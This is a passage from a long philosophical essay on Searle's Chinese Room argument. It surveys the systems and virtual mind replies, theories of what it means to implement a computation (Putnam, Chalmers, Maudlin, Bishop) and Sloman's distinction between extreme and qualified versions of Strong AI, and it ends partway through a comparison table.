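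Searle's other, more effective response was to ask what independent reason anyone has to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese. As far as he could tell, critics could cite only the inputs, the outputs and the program between them as evidence, and he had designed his example to challenge the idea that these are enough. If they were enough, he argued, his stomach would understand things too, because it can be described as processing information and running any number of programs. He also answered the objection that a stomach takes in food, not information. For the man, he said, the Chinese contains no more information than the food does, and outsiders could treat either as information if they liked.

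Searle's example of the stomach is a problem for anyone who counts all information processing as mental. McCarthy came close to this view in 1979, when he wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The example is less of a problem for someone who credits understanding only to particular programs, because there is no reason to think that a stomach runs a program for conversing in Chinese. McCarthy's point about ciphers supports this reply, since an interpreter would need a codebook about as long as the conversation to read a long Chinese conversation into someone's digestion. The conversation would then come from the codebook, not the stomach.

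Block shares Searle's doubt about whether the Chinese system is conscious, because consciousness may depend on how a machine carries out its symbol processing and not only on the processing itself. Elsewhere, Searle argued that only something capable of consciousness can have intentionality. As Block notes, this doctrine would support the Chinese Room argument, because a Chinese system without consciousness would then have no thoughts about hamburgers or anything else. But that support would depend on the doctrine and on a separate judgment that the system is not conscious, which the man's report cannot establish because it concerns only his own mind.

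### The virtual mind reply

Supporters of the systems reply say that the man and his materials together understand Chinese. In 1980, Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested a different answer, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Their answer, which philosophers now call the virtual mind reply, is that running the program may create a new subject, who is neither the man nor the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this subject to a character in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither set of traits belongs to the console. Strong AI then becomes the claim that running the right program creates understanding, no matter who has it.

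Cole argued for this reply from what the Chinese answers would have to contain. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants. A program that could pass for a native speaker in unrestricted conversation would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" Searle's own height, breakfast and politics would have no influence on the answers, which would come from the program and its database. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

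Cole also imagined a single program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The one who answers in Chinese and the one who answers in Korean have different memories and opinions, and each denies knowing the other's language. If both denials are true, these are two subjects, because nobody can both know and not know Korean. The system is one thing, so it cannot be identical with both, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Cole inferred that it is identical with neither. A supporter of the systems reply could answer that the system contains both subjects and understands both languages through them. The two replies would then differ mainly over what to call the one who understands.

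Cole's cases also suggest a test of who would be doing the understanding. Suppose a second clerk replaces the first at noon, and the Chinese answers continue with the same memories, opinions and jokes. The personality then depends on the program and its stored data rather than on the clerk. This would show that if anyone understands Chinese, it is not the clerk, but it would not show that anyone does. A novelist can write letters from two characters who know different things, and another novelist can continue the series in the same style, without either character having a mind.

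Consistent and sensible replies are not enough evidence either. Block describes a machine whose programmers list every opening remark a judge could type and write one sensible reply to each, as his imaginary Aunt Bubbles might give it. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered an hour's conversation. The machine only looks up these replies. It could never exist, because the list would be too long, but it would pass an hour's Turing test with a steady personality and, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a juke-box". Copeland warns against confusing this machine with Searle's room, since Searle allowed any program and SAM did not work by looking up whole replies.

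Evidence that something other than the man understands Chinese would therefore have to include how the replies are produced. The evidence would be stronger if the system used the same stored information about hamburgers to answer questions that no programmer had foreseen and to draw new inferences, and if it revised that information when the conversation revealed a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Georges Rey outlined a "modest mind" of this sort, which would perceive, reason, make decisions and translate between Chinese and its own internal representations. Rey argued that people would have to attribute to it the same states that they attribute to a Chinese speaker in order to explain its behaviour.

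Searle would accept all of this evidence but deny that it shows understanding, because it concerns only the program and what the program does. Block admits that people will see the Chinese system as a thinker only to the extent that they already find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible. That plausibility would have to come from the theory's success in explaining human and animal minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christian Kaernbach attempted a direct test of the virtual mind theory and reported negative results in 2005. A negative result can count against a second subject only if that subject would have left some trace in the experiment. If the operator simply wasn't aware of a second subject, that would not count, because the virtual mind reply predicts it.

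### Penrose and Harnad

The virtual mind reply depends on a point Penrose conceded in 1990, that a person carrying out an algorithm need not notice any awareness the algorithm has. If he was right, the fact that the man notices no understanding of Chinese does not logically imply that there is none.

He later sided with Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2002 he imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that there was "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that did not affect the consciousness of the person carrying out the algorithm, and he concluded that the Chinese Room refutes Strong AI. His two positions are consistent, because something can be logically possible and still very implausible. But the later one gives Searle less than he wanted, because it rests on a judgment of plausibility, and someone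 with a different theory of mind could judge differently.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thought that Searle's argument defeated the systems reply. In a 1989 paper he took the issue to be whether the program itself can be said to understand, and he has been scornful of virtual minds. Harnad links understanding closely to consciousness, and has argued that computers lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding something. This explains why he gives the man's report so much weight, since the man is the best witness to his own feelings. But the man cannot report what anyone else feels, so the link with feeling does not rule out a second subject. To rule one out, Harnad has to appeal to how odd it is to suppose that a man could create another mind inside himself by memorising a set of rules. Many people share his reaction, but it is a judgment of plausibility, like Penrose's.

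### Understanding as an emergent property

Shaffer thinks he can fill the gap in the systems reply without claiming that the man or the room understands. He grants everything in Searle's story, including that the man follows the rules perfectly and knows no Chinese. But Searle's conclusion also depends on the premise that if the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer imagines a world like ours, and perhaps our own, where a law of nature makes meaning emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid. Nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world, so Shaffer concludes that the premise is not a necessary truth.

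This defends only the weaker version of Strong AI, which is limited to the actual laws of nature, because in a world without Shaffer's law the same program could run without understanding. But Searle cannot refute the weaker version by pointing out that the man doesn't understand Chinese, since the law might give understanding to the system rather than to him.

### The size and speed of the program

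Shaffer's law applies only to "sufficiently rich" systems, and Dennett complained that Searle's story makes it easy to overlook how large and fast a convincing program would have to be. As Cole's questions about breakfast and Mao illustrate, the rules would have to contain something like a whole biography, along with most of what an ordinary adult knows about the world. A reader who pictures just a clerk with a rulebook and a pile of paper can easily feel sure that nothing there understands Chinese.

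In Block's 1978 thought experiment, the entire population of China telephone one another in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain. Critics said that such a system would work too slowly to notice ordinary events or hold a conversation. In the passage reprinted as *The China Brain*, Block replied that it was hard to see why the system's time scale should matter. An algorithm fixes the order of the steps but not how long they take. Anyone who holds that understanding also requires speed has therefore given up the view that running the program is enough, whatever runs it.

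A program's size is part of the program, so a supporter of Strong AI can appeal to it without conceding anything. Searle answered Dennett that Strong AI credits intentionality to the program itself, not to a computer large enough to produce it as a by-product. He also insisted that he was not relying on intuition, because it is a fact that he does not understand Chinese. He was right about himself, and a larger rulebook would not change that, since a man can follow a million rules as blindly as ten. But the rulebook's size does affect how confidently anyone can judge whether the whole system understands Chinese, and the fact about Searle does not settle that question.

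Copeland raises a related problem for Searle's "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who imitate the units of an artificial neural network. Copeland imagines them passing green tokens for excitatory signals and red tokens for inhibitory ones. A network able to converse in Chinese might have as many as a thousand million million connections. If the people imitate it only crudely, their failure to produce understanding is weak evidence about the network. An exact imitation would require a world so unlike ours that Copeland has no firm intuitions about what would happen there.

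### Counting opinions

In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that nearly everyone who knew anything about the field had dismissed the Chinese Room long ago, although it remained popular with non-experts. Searle had counted more than a hundred published attacks on the argument, and Dennett found at least seven were his own.

Neither numbers like these nor a poll asking philosophers whether the room understands Chinese would settle whether Searle's inference is valid, because people can give the same answer while disagreeing about the step from the man to the system. The Churchlands would say that the room does not understand Chinese, and Copeland would say the same if the program were SAM, yet all three reject Searle's argument. Someone else could accept the argument because they already believe that only conscious beings understand anything, without thinking that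 the man's ignorance proves much by itself.

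## What it takes to enact an algorithm

Most of the disagreement over who understands Chinese assumes that someone or something in the room is running the program. Whether that is true depends on what running a program involves, and Penrose questioned the advocates of Strong AI about this. He asked whether matter has to move through every step of the algorithm, or whether a printed description of the steps could be enough to produce awareness. He also asked why any material is needed if it makes no difference which material carries out the algorithm. On a Platonist view of mathematics, an algorithm exists timelessly, whether or not anyone runs it. Perhaps that existence would be enough for awareness, but Penrose wondered where the conscious sense of time passing would then come from.

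Penrose's questions are aimed at the idea that a person is a pattern. Living bodies constantly replace their atoms, and according to quantum mechanics any two particles of the same kind are identical. If someone swapped all of a man's particles for matching ones from the bricks of his house, he wrote, nothing would have happened. Only the arrangement distinguishes the man from the house, and an arrangement can pass from one material to another, as data passes from a disk to a screen. But the idea is of little use without a rule for deciding when a physical object has the pattern of a particular algorithm. Searle complained in 1990 that researchers had no agreed rule, despite their excellent mathematics and machines.

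### Putnam's theorem and Searle's wall

A simple rule would be that an object implements an algorithm if someone can match its successive physical states to the algorithm's successive states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that, by a rule like this, every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs Putnam's proof before criticising it.

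The proof relies on the principle that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from changing things around it always leave some trace. Putnam took an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a period of seven minutes. He labelled the rock's condition during the first minute *s*₁, during the second *s*₂, and so on, then defined A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". Under these definitions the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton's table requires. The method works for any automaton without inputs. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds, so Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be a foundation for studying the mind.

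Searle made a similar claim in less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle blamed the way people define computers, which requires only things that can count as 0s and 1s. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn could therefore suggest that trained pigeons could peck out the steps of a Turing machine. Nobody proposes to make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor can be brass or steel but has to produce a certain physical effect.

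If Putnam and Searle were right about this, Searle would hardly need the Chinese Room argument, because the room's walls would already be running the program for Chinese without the man's help. Strong AI would then imply that the walls understood Chinese.

### Four ticks of a clock

A digital clock shows how the mapping works and where it fails. Suppose an automaton has two rules: from A go to B, and from B go to A. Over four ticks, the clock reads 12:00, 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03. If 12:00 and 12:02 count as A, and 12:01 and 12:03 count as B, the clock goes through ABAB and follows both rules.

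The clock is a better candidate for implementing an algorithm than Putnam's rock. Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to pass from state A to state B, and that a slightly different breeze or temperature might have sent it into some other state. An implementation has to pass from A to B whenever it is in A. Clocks meet this requirement because each reading reliably leads to the next.

Chalmers also objects that a run may leave some of an automaton's states unused. Suppose the table has two more rules, from C to D and from D to C. The clock alone doesn't determine what it would do in C. Adding a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it, easily fixes this. With the dial at 1, the four readings count as ABAB, and with the dial at 2 they count as CDCD. Chalmers therefore concedes that anything containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and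 he thinks most physical objects contain both. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each starting state can lead to only one sequence of states.

Suppose the two-state automaton also takes an input. Before each tick it receives either a 0, which keeps it in the same state, or a 1, which switches it to the other. If the three inputs are 1, 1 and 1, it goes through ABAB, and the clock's states still seem to match the automaton's. But the table also specifies what the automaton would do if the second input were 0.

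| Clock reading | State required by inputs 1, 1, 1 | State required by inputs 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | A |
| 12:01 | B | B |
| 12:02 | A | B |
| 12:03 | B | A |

The clock reads 12:02 at the third tick whatever inputs it receives. No single mapping can make that reading count as A after one series of inputs and as B after the other. The clock matches the series of states the automaton passes through on one run, which Chalmers calls a trace. It lacks the structure that would have produced a different series from different inputs.

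### Separate parts for separate states

Chalmers found that the mapping can still work if the clock also keeps a list of the inputs it has received. "12:02 with the list 1, 1" and "12:02 with the list 1, 0" are then different physical states, so the first can count as A and the second as B. In general, any object with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every finite automaton whose outputs match its own.

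This leads to strange results. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Given a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device would count as an implementation of the second. Putnam had reached a similar conclusion, that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. As Chalmers puts it, two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike, provided each carried a video camera and a dial.

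He blamed the problem on treating each state of the automaton as a single item with no parts. In its place he proposed the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, whose state is a list of separate values, like the marks on the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Its table specifies how each new value depends on the old values and the inputs. A physical system implements a CSA only if it meets two conditions:

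- each value on the list has its own physical region in the system;
- for every entry in the table, including those that a particular run never uses, the system would be caused to take on the right new values if it were in the relevant state and received the relevant input.

Keeping records no longer works. Suppose a system has three parts, each with its own record of the inputs. What the first part does next depends only on its own record and the new input, but according to the automaton's table, it should usually depend on the other two parts as well. Each part could record the contents of all three, but then the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. An automaton complex enough for a mind would have far more than three parts, and Chalmers calculated that the records for a fraction of a second of a brain's activity would be larger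 than the universe.

He admitted that the definition has two problems. The first is that these impossibly large systems still satisfy it, although intuitively they don't run the program. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out the details. This problem matters more to someone who thinks the right computation produces a mind as a matter of logical necessity than to someone who thinks it does so only under the actual laws of nature. The second problem is that the definition may exclude ordinary computers with virtual memory, because they move a value from one physical location to another as space becomes free.

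Neither gap supports Searle's claim that his wall runs WordStar. If someone altered the molecules that supposedly stood for a letter in a WordStar document, the rest of the wall would almost certainly not change in the way the program requires. Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because something is a symbol, a 0 or a 1 only to someone who treats it as one.

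Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose among several computational descriptions of one object, since a single computer can run many programs at once. He denies that this choice determines whether any of the descriptions is true. This is a good answer about running a program, because engineers decide by convention which voltage to call 1, but they do not decide whether one voltage causes another. His answer does not settle what the symbols mean, since a machine that followed the rulebook for ▲ and ● would have the same causes and effects under either interpretation.

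### Replays and idle machinery

A recording of a run does not satisfy Chalmers's definition. He writes that a videotape of his life might go through the same series of states that he did, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could play out in only one way. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined a more elaborate replay, in which someone cuts the connections between a man's neurons and fits each neuron with a cartridge that stimulates it at exactly the moments when it would have fired. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin points out that such a brain no longer runs its old program. In the intact brain, a neuron would have stayed silent if its neighbour had not fired, but with the cartridges it fires whatever its neighbour does.

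Maudlin thought that replays of this kind posed no problem for computational theories of mind, but he designed a machine that he thought did. He wanted to know how little a machine could do and still run a program, a question close to Penrose's about moving bits of matter. He did not allow tricks like Putnam's, such as counting a rock as changing state merely because it sits on a table for another minute. According to *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, his argument therefore assumes that the right restrictions on what a system would have done rule out mappings onto arbitrary objects.

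He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that runs a program which, according to some computational theory, produces a conscious experience such as a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Since Maudlin knows in advance what Klara will do with one particular starting arrangement of water, he can build a second machine, Olympia, in three stages:

1. He rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second trough at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
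2. He replaces Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking open the drains of others. It makes the same changes that Klara would have made, but without checking whether any trough is full.
3. He puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still, in the state Klara would have reached at that trough. If the water is not at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The copy then takes over and the arm stops.

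The arm alone only replays a run of the program. Olympia as a whole would also respond correctly to any other arrangement of water, as the program requires. But with the expected arrangement, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and every copy of Klara stays still. The arm does the same thing whether or not the copies are connected.

According to the computational theory, Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone does not. Maudlin thinks this cannot be right, because what someone experiences at a given time should depend only on the physical activity at that time. An object that does nothing and affects nothing should make no difference. He imagines slipping a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching them. The copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program and, according to the theory, its toothache should vanish. Or suppose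 the chains slowly rust until one day they would snap if a float pulled on them. The theory implies that the toothache stops that day, even though nothing else in the machine changes.

A defender of the theory might answer that the physical activity does change, because the machine would now behave differently in other circumstances. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, a ball launched differently would now take a different path, but this ball still rolls down the same path for the same reasons.

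Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note and says it needs separate discussion. One reply is to require that a running program's transitions come from a mechanism that is actually operating, which might exclude Olympia's arm. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also defends the possibility of a computational theory, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Someone who drew that distinction could say that Olympia can carry out Klara's computations but does not do so on the planned run. However, this defence implies that having the right dispositions is not enough for running a program, which is close to what Maudlin wanted to establish. He preferred a functionalism based on the causes that actually produce behaviour.

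Searle's argument was about understanding, which depends less on what is happening at a given moment than a toothache does. People who know Chinese still know it when they are asleep. Maudlin acknowledged this difference, but objected that it would be absurd if Olympia solved a problem intelligently without the pieces of metal but stupidly with them, when its movements were exactly the same.

The objection is much weaker if we distinguish between having an ability and using it. A pilot sitting beside a working autopilot can land the plane, even though the autopilot lands it. The copies of Klara are in a similar position. Olympia has an ability while its chains are intact and loses it when they rust, but the arm's movements don't use that ability in either case. Idle machinery can therefore affect what a system is able to understand, even if it contributes nothing to a particular answer.

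### Bishop and the single run

Mark Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, accepts that a rock does not implement a whole program, but argues that it can match a single run, and that this is enough to pose a problem for Strong AI. He begins with a simple machine that Turing described. A wheel turns through a third of a circle every second unless a brake holds it, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. A full description of the machine has to branch, because the wheel's next position depends on the brake. But if the brake stays off, the wheel passes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and any counter can match this series by Putnam's method.

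Suppose a robot has conscious experiences for a few minutes because its computer runs a certain program on certain inputs from its sensors. Once the inputs are fixed, the computer goes through a single series of states, and Bishop maps that series onto the states of a counter. If the series produced the robot's experiences, the counter must have them too, and so must every other open physical system. Tiny minds, which he calls "pixies", would then be everywhere. Bishop considers this absurd, so he rejects the assumption that running a program can produce experience.

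Douglas Hofstadter objected that nobody can construct such a mapping until the run is over, because the program's states aren't known beforehand. Bishop answers that one can run the robot again with the same inputs, this time with the mapping ready in advance. Supporters of Strong AI would still say that the robot has experiences during the second run.

Chalmers objects that the counter would not have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and in *Dancing with Pixies* he supports his argument with a thought experiment modelled on one that Chalmers had used to defend machine consciousness. In it, a robot looks at the bright red uniforms at a basketball game. At each point where its program could have branched, someone deletes a branch that this run does not take. The robot still behaves the same way and enters the same states. If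 its experience of red faded or suddenly disappeared, the cause would have to be the removal of instructions that the computer never carried out. Bishop concludes that the experience must survive even when the program has been reduced to a single unbranching series.

This is persuasive about the unused branches, for much the same reason as Maudlin's pieces of metal. But it doesn't show that a counter shares the robot's experiences. Deleting unused branches leaves the parts that were active on this run, so a value from the camera still affects a value in memory, which affects what the robot says. A counter has no separate parts that act on one another in this way. Bishop therefore needs the further assumption that experience depends only on the series of labelled states, and not on how the parts produce one another's states. Someone can give up Chalmers's claim about unused branches and still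 reject that assumption.

Bishop gives a second argument that sensitivity to inputs is unnecessary. If a fault left a red image stuck in the robot's visual memory, the robot would report red whatever was in front of it, and its experience would presumably be unchanged. But the fault only cuts the program off from the camera, and a green image in the visual memory would still have made the robot report green. Chalmers had made the same point about people who cannot see, hear or move. Their brains would still respond to stimulation further along the nerves, so a description of their minds in terms of inputs remains correct if that stimulation counts as the input.

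Even if Bishop is right about experience, his argument may not extend to understanding. He considers an automaton that recognises which strings of symbols belong to a language, and accepts that this ability may depend on how it would have treated other strings. A counter matched to one Chinese conversation could not have answered a different question. Anyone who thinks understanding Chinese includes being able to answer different questions can therefore deny that the counter understands, whatever they say about its experiences.

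### Whether the man runs the program

The man in the room is a far better candidate for implementing a program than the wall or the counter. If the people outside had sent in a different question, he would have looked up different rules and given a different answer. The marks on his sheets are physically separate, and a change to one would change what he wrote on another. As long as he follows the rules reliably, the man, books and paper together meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the program. Hauser's doubts about the man's speed and mistakes concern whether any actual person could be that reliable.

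Chalmers finds two implementations in the room, one supported by the causal organisation of the man's brain and the other by that of the marks on paper. The man helps the marks affect one another, but the causal relations between the marks are as real as those between silicon chips or neurons. In a later discussion cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers compares the man to a "demon" whose own conscious states are irrelevant to the system he keeps going.

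In 1991, the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the man in the room properly implements the program. He argued that in a genuine implementation, a symbol must directly cause what happens next, without a person in between who reads it and acts on it. Searle's room and a Chinese speaker's brain would then be different machines, even if they followed the same rules, and we could conclude nothing about the brain's program from the man's failure to understand. Searle found this argument desperate. He replied that Fodor was claiming the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out, and Searle could find no argument for this claim.

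Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange if "implement" has its usual meaning. In his 1990 address, he had used the example of long division, which he could do consciously and a computer could do without consciousness. Following Turing, he held that both were implementing the same algorithm. Fodor's condition would imply that the Wrens who deciphered German messages never carried out Turing's procedures. It would also be hard to apply to ordinary computers, in which a number in memory has no effect until a processor reads it. An intermediary is therefore not enough to disqualify a system. Fodor would need to explain why a conscious intermediary is different, and he would have to cite something besides the program.

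It is less clear whether the man meets Chalmers's definition when he memorises everything. Chalmers requires a separate physical region for each part of the program's state, and the man's memories of different sheets may share neurons. If they do, he does not strictly meet the definition, although Chalmers admits that this requirement may be too strict. A critic could use this point against Searle's answer to the systems reply, but not against the original room, where the sheets of paper are separate.

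### Whether enaction is already causal

Chalmers's account answers most of Penrose's questions. To enact an algorithm, some matter has to change, and its changes have to cause further changes in the way the program specifies. These causes and effects involve the passage of time. A printed description of an algorithm does not enact it, because no mark on the page changes as a result of any other. The existence of the algorithm as a timeless mathematical object is not enough either, because such an object causes nothing. The dispute over Olympia leaves open how much of the machinery has to be active on a given run.

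Enacting an algorithm therefore involves causes and effects. In Penrose's phrase "merely the enaction", "merely" means that no special material, such as neurons, is needed, but it can't mean that causes and effects aren't needed. This weakens Searle's reply to the Churchlands, which gave them only two options, abstract syntax or the physics of the machine. A defender of Strong AI can choose a third, the causal organisation that the program and the machine's physics produce together. A wall lacks this organisation, though many different materials could have it.

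The same point does not defend Strong AI against the Chinese Room, because the room has this causal organisation too. Critics who appeal to causes must either say that the organisation of the marks on paper produces an understanding the man lacks, or name a further causal condition that the room fails to meet. Chalmers expects the marks to have a mind separate from the man's, but only on the assumption that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind. He calls that assumption neither implausible nor obvious, and the account of implementation "the easy half" of the story.

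## Extreme and qualified versions of Strong AI

Some critics of Searle think that a computer could understand Chinese even though the room does not. The man in the room runs the same program as the computer, so these critics need some other difference between the two. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), the philosopher Aaron Sloman looked for that difference in how the man and the computer each produce the program's steps. He thought that Searle and most of his opponents were arguing about two different claims, both called Strong AI.

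### Two meanings of "Strong AI"

According to the extreme thesis, mental states occur whenever a certain pattern of processes occurs, no matter what produces it. According to the qualified thesis, the processes must also come about in the right sort of way. Sloman called these claims "strong strong AI" and "weak strong AI". He held that Searle attacks the extreme thesis, while most of Searle's opponents defend the qualified one. In 1985 he wrote that Searle's real target, the claim that any instantiation of a suitable program would understand, was "an extreme and implausible thesis".

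Let P be the right program for Chinese, and let W be the right way of producing its steps. The two claims are then:

- Extreme thesis: whatever instantiates P understands Chinese.
- Qualified thesis: whatever instantiates P in way W understands Chinese.

If the man instantiates P and nothing in the room understands Chinese, the extreme thesis is false. The qualified thesis is false only if the man also instantiates P in way W, and Searle gives no argument that he does.

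Someone who says that a computer with the right program would understand Chinese could mean either thesis. The two theses differ only over unusual ways of running a program, which people who build ordinary computers have little reason to think about.

The most unusual way for a program's pattern of states to occur is by pure coincidence. Suppose someone erases a computer's program but leaves the machine switched on. Electrical faults then flip bits in its memory, and for ten seconds the bits happen to go through exactly the states the program would have produced while answering a question in Chinese. Each change has a separate cause, and no state produces the next. If the mere occurrence of the pattern were enough for understanding, the machine would have understood Chinese for ten seconds.

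Few people would accept this, but they can reject it without adopting the qualified thesis. By Chalmers's definition of implementation, the faulty machine never ran the program, because a different question would not have led to different states. The extreme thesis therefore has a loose form, in which any matching series of states is enough, and a strict form, in which only a genuine instantiation of the program is enough. The room tests the strict form, since the man really carries out the program.

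Sloman (1992) distinguished eight versions of the Strong AI thesis in *The emperor's real mind*, a long review of Penrose's book. He traced some of the ambiguity to disagreement about how a program must be related to behaviour. A program might control what a machine does, or it might merely describe it, as an astronomer's equations describe a planet's path. Sloman thought the excessively strong versions, which he said Penrose and Searle attack, were not worth defending or attacking. He called the weaker versions problematic and did not claim that they were established.

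### The bored interpreter

Sloman's case for the qualified thesis begins with why people attribute minds to one another. They expect a friend, an enemy or a colleague to behave coherently and reliably, even in new situations. Past behaviour supports this expectation only if whatever produced it will keep working. A system might converse perfectly in Chinese today without there being any such basis for expecting it to continue, and Sloman described two ways this could happen.

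The system in Searle's room depends on a human interpreter. Even if someone could speed the man up enough to hold a conversation, he would have to perform millions of steps, and tiredness, boredom, stubbornness or a mistake could interfere with any of them.

The man's job demands great accuracy. If an answer takes a million steps and he makes one mistake in every 10,000, he will make about 100 mistakes per answer, and his chance of making none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. To get 999 out of 1,000 answers entirely right, he could make only about one mistake in a billion steps.

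Sloman thought this supported Searle's claim that a mind requires machinery with the right causal powers, though he rejected Searle's other conclusions. Defenders of AI usually treated Searle's talk of causal powers as a mystery, but Sloman took it to mean that a mind needs parts that work reliably.

But Searle can meet this objection by changing the story. Whitmer already assumes that the man is as fast and clever as the program requires, and Searle could add that he never makes mistakes, tires or rebels. The man would still not know that any of the symbols refers to hamburgers. A defender of the qualified thesis would then have to accept that the larger system understands Chinese, as supporters of the systems reply do, or find some other condition that the man fails to meet.

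Unreliability of this kind probably does not rule out understanding either. If any computer can understand Chinese, it could presumably do so while sitting beside a technician who might turn it off or scramble its memory at any moment. The computer would depend on his choices at every step, just as the Chinese program depends on the man's. As long as the technician leaves it alone, his presence seems irrelevant to what the computer understands, although it makes the computer less reliable.

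Sloman has a partial answer, because he denied that there is a sharp line between things that understand and things that don't. He thought the word "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, and that different people, animals and machines can have different ones. An unreliable room would then lack one feature of human understanding but might have many others. This makes the reliability condition more plausible, but it also means that failing the condition does not establish Searle's conclusion that the room understands nothing.

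### The lookup table

Sloman's other example is a huge table of questions and answers. A programmer anticipates everything the testers will ask and stores a suitable answer to each question. The machine passes all their tests, but it might still produce "nasty surprises later", because no finite set of tests can show that a machine would pass others. The testers could have asked countless other questions that a Chinese speaker would have answered and the table would not.

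Sloman considered this a deeper kind of unreliability than the interpreter's boredom, which may stop him from following his rules. Even a table that works perfectly can lack an answer because the programmer never wrote one.

Addition is a small example. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and answers every question in that range, but it has no entry for 100 plus 1. Someone who knows how to add column by column and carry can answer this question and any longer one. A misprint in the table also makes only one answer wrong, while a person who has learned the wrong rule for carrying makes the same sort of mistake repeatedly.

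A table for conversation would be far larger. Suppose a judge types remarks of exactly 100 Chinese characters, choosing from 3,000 different characters. The number of possible remarks is

3,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10³⁴⁷,

or roughly 10³⁴⁸. Most of them are gibberish, but a judge might type gibberish, so the table needs a reply to each. By comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

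Those entries cover only the opening remark. Penrose recalls Turing's suggestion that by 2000 a computer might achieve a 30 per cent success rate against an average interrogator after five minutes of questions. If the judge makes five remarks in that time, the reply to the fifth may depend on the other four, so the table needs about 10¹⁷³⁹ entries, one for every possible series of five. No brain could store such a table, so people must produce their replies in some other way.

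Block's imaginary machine, which covers every conversation a judge could have within an hour, is a problem for Sloman's argument. Sloman objects to his own table because a tester may ask something the programmer did not foresee. Block's programmers have foreseen everything, so their machine will never behave unexpectedly during that hour. If Block is right that it has the intelligence of a juke-box, unreliability cannot be the whole reason such machines lack intelligence.

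Sloman gave a better reason in his 1992 review, where he argued that whether a thing is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not on the behaviour itself. Block's machine correctly answers a question about hamburgers and a later one about beef without using any stored information about hamburgers for either. The programmers worked out both replies when they filled in the table. A Chinese speaker uses the same knowledge in both replies and could use it in many others.

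Reliability is then useful mainly as a clue to how a machine works. Dennett argued that people may treat anything as having beliefs and goals if this makes its behaviour easier to predict or explain, which he called taking "the intentional stance". Sloman thought this risky when the only evidence is behaviour, as in the Turing test. He wanted people to justify it by also taking Dennett's "design stance", which means considering how the thing is built to work. He admitted that programs more flexible than the table have a milder form of its weakness, which he called painfully evident in the AI programs of his day. Yale's SAM, for example, could not handle events outside its scripts.

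Penrose also treated behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what makes something a mind. He compared using the Turing test to estimating the mass of a distant star. The star has its mass however well anyone measures it, and a better theory may bring a better method, such as observing a planet in orbit around it. He thought that until there is a better theory of consciousness, passing the test would be a fairly strong reason to attribute consciousness to a machine. Sloman expected better criteria to come from studying how minds are designed, while Penrose expected them to come from new physics.

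### Four cases

The lookup table also shows how Strong AI differs from the view that behaviour alone is enough for a mind. Searle combined the two when he reviewed *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology edited by Hofstadter and Dennett, in The New York Review of Books. He ascribed three theses to supporters of Strong AI, one of which was that passing the Turing test is conclusive proof of mental states. But someone can hold that running the right program is enough for understanding and deny that giving the right answers is enough, because different programs can give the same answers.

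The table below shows which of four systems understand Chinese according to each view. All four reply as a native speaker would, at least for a while.

| System | Behaviour is enough | Extreme thesis | Qualified thesis |
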